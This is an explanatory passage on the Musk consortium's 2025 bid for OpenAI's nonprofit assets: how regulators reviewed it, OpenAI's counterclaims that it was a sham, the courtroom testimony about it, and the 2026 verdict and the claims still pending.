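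The nonprofit's percentage may also have risen late in the process. In September 2025 OpenAI was planning a nonprofit stake of about $100 billion, which would have been about 20% at a $500 billion valuation. Public Citizen objected, arguing that the money should go to new, independent charities. If the percentage then rose to 26%, it did so in the last weeks of the regulators' review, eight months after the board refused the bid. The $100 billion was just above Musk's offer, which could be a coincidence or a sign that OpenAI wanted to beat it.

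The bid's largest effect may have been to raise the price of ending the charity's control. If the charity gave up control, OpenAI would have to defend a price well below $97.4 billion or issue many more shares. Keeping the charity in control avoided most of this problem. That is a plausible reason for the May decision, but neither the board nor the attorneys general gave it in any public document.

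The San Francisco Foundation's *Petition to Attorney General re OpenAI* (2025), filed by civic groups in April, asked Bonta to ensure that any valuation of the charitable assets would "equal or exceed $97.4 billion", the amount of the bid. OpenAI's lawyers replied in a footnote that the bid would have "no relevance" even if it were genuine, because control was not changing hands. That was a fair reason to exclude any premium a buyer would pay for control. But the nonprofit was still exchanging its claim on future profits for shares, and a serious offer for all its assets would have been some evidence of what that claim was worth.

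The consortium's offer hurt Musk's standing as a defender of the charity when he asked Bonta's office for permission to sue OpenAI on the state's behalf. The office refused in a letter of April 14, 2025, partly because it appeared that Musk "seeks the charitable assets for his own use", according to MLex's *California AG refuses Musk requests to sue Altman, OpenAI* (2025). *Musk Rips Calif. AG Decision To Not Join Suit Against OpenAI* (Eslinger, 2025) reported that Musk's side complained the office had mischaracterized or misunderstood the consortium. His lawyer added that Musk did not want to buy OpenAI if its nonprofit structure stayed as it was, according to Reuters' *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2025).

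Neither Bonta's memorandum nor Jennings's October announcement mentions the bid. Moelis may have considered it when advising Delaware, but the announcement does not describe the bank's analysis.

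## The bid in the Musk v. OpenAI court record

Musk sued, alleging that he gave OpenAI about $38 million as a charity and that Altman and Brockman then turned it into a business for their own profit, with Microsoft's backing. By the time of the trial, he had dropped all but two of the 26 claims in his November 2024 complaint. Fortune (2026) reported that he wanted up to $134 billion for OpenAI's charitable arm, OpenAI's return to nonprofit status, and the removal of Altman and Brockman.

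The bid arrived while a judge was considering Musk's request for a preliminary injunction, an emergency order that would have stopped the restructuring until trial. Musk had asked for the injunction in November 2024, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the federal court in Oakland heard argument on February 4, 2025. Toberoff sent the offer six days later.

OpenAI's lawyers filed the letter on February 12 and argued that it contradicted Musk's case, because he was telling the court that the charity's assets must not pass into private hands while offering to buy them with a group of private investors. Musk's lawyers responded the same day that he would withdraw the bid if the board halted the conversion and preserved the charity's mission. Otherwise, they argued, the charity should receive what an independent buyer would pay.

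Musk's two positions are easier to reconcile than OpenAI suggested, because a person can oppose a sale and still insist on a proper price if it goes ahead. But his offer to withdraw fits poorly with his public promise to make OpenAI open and safe again, since it would have left the people he was accusing of betraying the company in charge of it. It is also unclear whether Valor and the other bidders had agreed to the condition, which does not appear in the letter.

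Gonzalez Rogers denied the injunction on March 4. She had still made no finding about the bid.

### OpenAI's counterclaims

On April 9, 2025, OpenAI filed two counterclaims, both against Musk and xAI only, calling the offer a "sham bid" made to disrupt OpenAI rather than to buy it. Valor appears once in the counterclaims, in the list of bidders, and OpenAI accuses it of nothing individually. The bidders other than xAI were not parties to the lawsuit, so OpenAI would have had to add them, and it may have seen little to gain from suing a group of investment firms.

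The first claim is for unfair competition under a California statute that covers unfair and fraudulent business practices. OpenAI alleges that the bid was unfair because Musk and xAI meant it to weaken a competitor, and fraudulent because they misled the public into thinking they wanted to buy the assets. On this claim, OpenAI seeks restitution and an order barring similar conduct.

The second claim, which depends heavily on the first, is for interference with OpenAI's relationships with investors, employees and customers. It could bring damages, including punitive ones. Interfering with a competitor's business is not unlawful in itself, so OpenAI has to show that the conduct was wrongful for a separate reason, and it cites the alleged violation of the unfair competition statute. If a court decided that the bid was genuine, both claims would probably fail.

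OpenAI's evidence that the bid was a sham was mostly circumstantial. OpenAI cited the missing proof of financing and described the investors as "close confederates" of Musk whose fortunes depended largely on his companies. That description fits Valor, which had put billions of dollars into SpaceX and xAI, but it doesn't settle whether Valor meant to buy. A firm that owes much of its success to Musk might join a sham bid for him, but he would also turn to such a firm first if he were really raising money.

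The most damaging allegation concerns the CNBC interview in which Ron Baron put his commitment at $5 million. OpenAI alleges that Baron became flustered when asked about the bid and admitted he had done very little work on it and had not been following it closely. He first described the money as a personal commitment, although the letter named his firm. If all seven named bidders had promised the same amount, the total would have been $35 million towards a $97.375 billion purchase. Nobody has disclosed what the other six promised, so Baron's figure may be unusually low.

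According to OpenAI, Baron's remark about "discovery" and getting "behind the wall" reflected how someone had pitched the bid to him. OpenAI infers that this was "plainly" Musk. "Discovery" usually means the exchange of evidence that a court can compel in a lawsuit, and on that reading the remark is close to an admission. But Baron is a fund manager and may have been using the word loosely for due diligence, which every serious buyer wants. He was speaking on television and not under oath, so a court would want to hear from him directly before relying on OpenAI's summary.

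OpenAI's last piece of evidence is the price, which it calls a joking reference to 974 Praf, a character in Iain Banks's science fiction novel *Look to Windward*. It took this idea from a newspaper commentary. The match is inexact, because the letter offered $97.375 billion, which only rounds to 97.4. A joke in the price also wouldn't show that the offer was fake. Musk's 2022 offer for Twitter was $54.20 a share, which many people took as a reference to cannabis, and he bought the company.

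OpenAI alleges less harm from the bid than the surrounding rhetoric suggests. It says it spent money on advisers and on legal and financial analyses, and took senior employees away from their work to brief the board. It also alleges that the bid made its dealings with investors more expensive and "may ultimately" raise its cost of capital, but it does not identify an investor who withdrew or demanded better terms. OpenAI had announced its $40 billion funding round nine days before filing these allegations.

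Toberoff replied in a press statement that if the board had genuinely considered the bid, as it was obliged to, it would have seen how serious the offer was. He also found it telling that OpenAI thought paying fair market value for the charity's assets would interfere with its plans. This is a good point, because a high price for charitable assets is only a problem for someone who hopes to get them for less. His claim about the board is harder to assess. OpenAI alleges that its board formally studied the bid with outside analysis, but also says it recognized the bid as a feint. Toberoff offered no evidence of financing.

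### Rulings before the trial

Musk and xAI asked Gonzalez Rogers to dismiss the counterclaims. She refused on August 12, 2025, in an order that The American Bazaar quotes. The same order dismissed some claims that Musk had rewritten after an earlier dismissal. PYMNTS's *Judge Lets OpenAI’s Harassment Claims Against Musk Proceed* described the counterclaims as legally sufficient to go forward. At this stage, a judge assumes that the alleged facts are true and decides only whether they would amount to a violation of the law, so Gonzalez Rogers did not decide whether the bid was a sham.

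Nine days later, Fortune reported that a newly public court filing showed Musk had asked Mark Zuckerberg to help finance the bid. OpenAI was trying to get documents about the approach from Meta. It relied on Musk's sworn answers to written questions, so the approach is better established than most of what OpenAI alleges.

Musk's approach to Zuckerberg is some evidence that the bid was serious, since Musk had once challenged him to a cage fight and had little reason to ask him for money he didn't intend to use. It also suggests that the consortium did not have all the money it needed. Meta also competed with OpenAI, so Zuckerberg, like Musk, might have welcomed a disruption to it whether or not the purchase went through.

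OpenAI could not examine any of this in detail before the trial because the court postponed discovery on the bid that August. This is the main reason the public record contains so little about Valor. Discovery would normally have provided the bidders' messages, any commitments they signed and any analysis they did of the price. Without it, OpenAI could not test Musk's account of the bid, and Musk could not easily use such documents to show that the bidders were serious.

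Musk asked Judge Gonzalez Rogers to keep the jury from hearing any evidence about xAI's business practices, its chatbot Grok and the February 2025 offer, arguing that it was irrelevant and unfairly prejudicial. *Pretrial Order No. 2* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), dated March 25, granted the request only in part. Gonzalez Rogers called Musk's involvement in xAI "highly relevant", especially the extent to which xAI competed with OpenAI, because his credibility and financial incentives were at issue. She ruled out a "mini-trial" about xAI but refused to exclude the testimony and exhibits that Musk had objected to. She did not discuss the bid separately in her reasoning.

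In the same order, she allowed OpenAI's witnesses to testify that the company had negotiated with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, but not that both had decided not to object to the restructuring. This limit also affected the bid, because Musk's side would soon explain the bid as a message to California's attorney general.

### Birchall's testimony

Musk had tried to keep the bid away from the jury, but his own lawyers brought it up on April 30, 2026. According to Elizabeth Lopatto's account in The Verge, Musk's money manager, Birchall, was near the end of his testimony about donations when a colleague passed a note to the lawyer questioning him. The lawyer then asked whether Birchall was familiar with xAI's bid for OpenAI's assets.

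Birchall testified that Altman was "on both sides of the table", negotiating for both the nonprofit and the for-profit business and trying to discount the nonprofit's assets. He said the bidders had wanted to "create a market bid that would need to be considered by the attorney general". OpenAI's lawyers objected, and the judge struck the answer because Birchall had not explained how he knew this. Musk's lawyer then questioned him about it again in smaller steps.

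In cross-examination, OpenAI's lawyer Bradley Wilson asked Birchall how much of this he had learned from anyone other than lawyers. Birchall answered that he would have a hard time untangling that. Wilson asked the judge to strike all of Birchall's testimony about the bid, and she sent the jury home early.

Gonzalez Rogers herself then questioned Birchall. He did not recall discussing the bid with Musk. When she asked why the investors he had called would want to join, he said Musk and his circle had longstanding relationships with them. As far as he knew, nobody in the group had internal OpenAI documents. He said the price had come from the legal team, not from Musk, and he could not recall anyone but Toberoff producing an analysis behind it.

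The judge said she was "still struggling" with how he could have held conversations to raise such a sum and not remember them even in general terms. "You must have been very convincing," she told him. "You're not very convincing today."

If Birchall was right that the price came from the lawyers, Musk is less likely to have taken it from a novel, though a lawyer could have passed on a number Musk had chosen. There was apparently no other analysis, which matters more for Valor because a private equity firm would normally study a purchase itself before committing money. Valor may have done so without telling Birchall, or may have expected to do so after OpenAI opened its books.

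Birchall's explanation also supported part of what OpenAI had alleged. Both sides say the bidders meant to influence the price put on the nonprofit's assets. They disagree about whether this was a legitimate way to protect a charity and whether the bidders would have completed the purchase. A bid can be both a tactic and a real offer. If the attorney general had insisted on a sale to the highest bidder, the group could have ended up buying OpenAI.

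The judge's questions also exposed a tension between Birchall's testimony and an earlier privilege claim by Musk's side. Birchall testified that the bid was strictly a business deal and that no lawyer had told him it was part of the litigation. But during Musk's deposition before the trial, his lawyer Steven Molo had objected to questions about the bid on the ground that the communications were privileged. Privilege covers legal advice and does not generally extend to business negotiations. Musk's lawyers therefore had little basis for withholding so much about the bid unless it was part of their legal strategy, which would strengthen OpenAI's claim that it was a litigation tactic.

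Toberoff's two roles made this worse. He had sent the offer as the group's lawyer while representing Musk in the lawsuit. The judge asked about his work for some of the other bidders, and Birchall testified that he had not known about that work. The reports do not identify those bidders, so it is unclear whether Valor was one of them.

Gonzalez Rogers finished by asking who had written the note. The lawyer who had passed it said a junior lawyer had. After a silence, Toberoff stood up and took responsibility, saying he had thought it "appropriate". The judge replied, "Sounds like you wanted to open the door, then." She meant that by raising the bid, Musk's side might have given OpenAI the right to explore it.

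*OpenAI Judge Pauses Trial To Probe Musk Attys On $97B Bid* (Atkins, 2026) gives a different account, reporting that Musk's lawyers had already opened the subject of the bid to questioning by failing to object to a document during Musk's cross-examination. Both accounts could be true, since Musk finished testifying just before Birchall began.

The next day the judge said she would strike Birchall's testimony about the bid, according to Swift (2026) in *Musk fixer's testimony about $97bn bid for OpenAI will be struck*. She also criticized Toberoff for eliciting "waste of time" testimony and for being slow to admit his part in the note. *Don't 'Throw' Young Attys Under Bus, Judge Warns Musk Atty* (Atkins, 2026) reports that she told him he "shouldn't throw young lawyers under the bus".

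### What other witnesses said

Bret Taylor, OpenAI's chairman, testified on May 12 that the offer had surprised him. He said it came from "a group of for-profit investors" and "felt contradictory to the spirit of the lawsuit" (Hairsine, 2026, *OpenAI boss Sam Altman says Musk wanted control of company*). OpenAI's lawyers had made the same argument in February 2025. Taylor was describing how the bid looked to the board, so his testimony doesn't establish what the bidders intended.

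The judge had decided to strike the explanation of the bid given by Birchall, Musk's money manager, before Taylor, OpenAI's chairman, gave his. This order helped OpenAI because the jurors could consider Taylor's explanation but not Birchall's. Musk does not appear to have explained the bid in his testimony.

Altman testified the same day that Musk "did try to kill" OpenAI. He cited Musk's founding of xAI, his attempts to hire OpenAI's staff and "business interference" as examples, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). "Business interference" echoes OpenAI's second counterclaim and could cover the bid. Altman had been more direct outside court in February 2025, when he suggested that Musk was just trying to slow OpenAI down.

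Both sides had finished presenting evidence by May 14, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). Neither Gracias nor anyone else from Valor appears to have testified. The closest thing to evidence about Valor's part was Birchall's statement, with the jury out of the room, that he had called the other members of the consortium, presumably including Valor. He gave no details about any one firm.

### The verdict and the claims that remain

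On May 18, 2026, the nine jurors found unanimously that Musk had sued too late. They deliberated for less than two hours, according to The Ringer (2026). Their verdict was advisory, so it did not bind the judge, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted it the same day, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

Musk filed his federal suit in August 2024, and the legal time limits were two or three years, depending on the claim. He testified that he had no basis for suing earlier, but he also said he had told Altman in 2020 that OpenAI looked "hypocritical" after its deal with Microsoft, according to The Verge's live blog (2026). The jurors decided that he had known enough to sue years earlier. They therefore did not decide his central accusation, that Altman and Brockman had abandoned OpenAI's mission, according to Bloomberg Law's *Jury Says Musk Waited Too Long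 to Sue OpenAI* (2026).

The jurors decided what Musk knew before he sued. The consortium made its offer six months after he sued, so the verdict has no bearing on whether the bid was genuine.

Musk promised to appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. In a statement quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*, he argued that the result would set "a precedent to loot charities". It is unclear whether he has filed the appeal. Parts of the case remain open, and a losing party usually has to wait until the trial court has dealt with every claim, unless the judge enters a separate judgment on some of them.

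Musk's antitrust claims are among those parts. On July 1, 2026, Gonzalez Rogers appointed R. David Proctor, a senior federal judge in Alabama, to mediate them, according to MLex's *US judge appoints mediator for antitrust claims in Musk dispute against OpenAI* (2026). He will also mediate "counterclaims", which would include OpenAI's claims over the bid if they are still pending. The May trial did not resolve those claims. A settlement could end them without a court ruling on whether the bid was a sham, and the bidders' records might then never become public. If mediation fails and the counterclaims go forward, OpenAI could seek the discovery that the court postponed in 2025, including from Valor.
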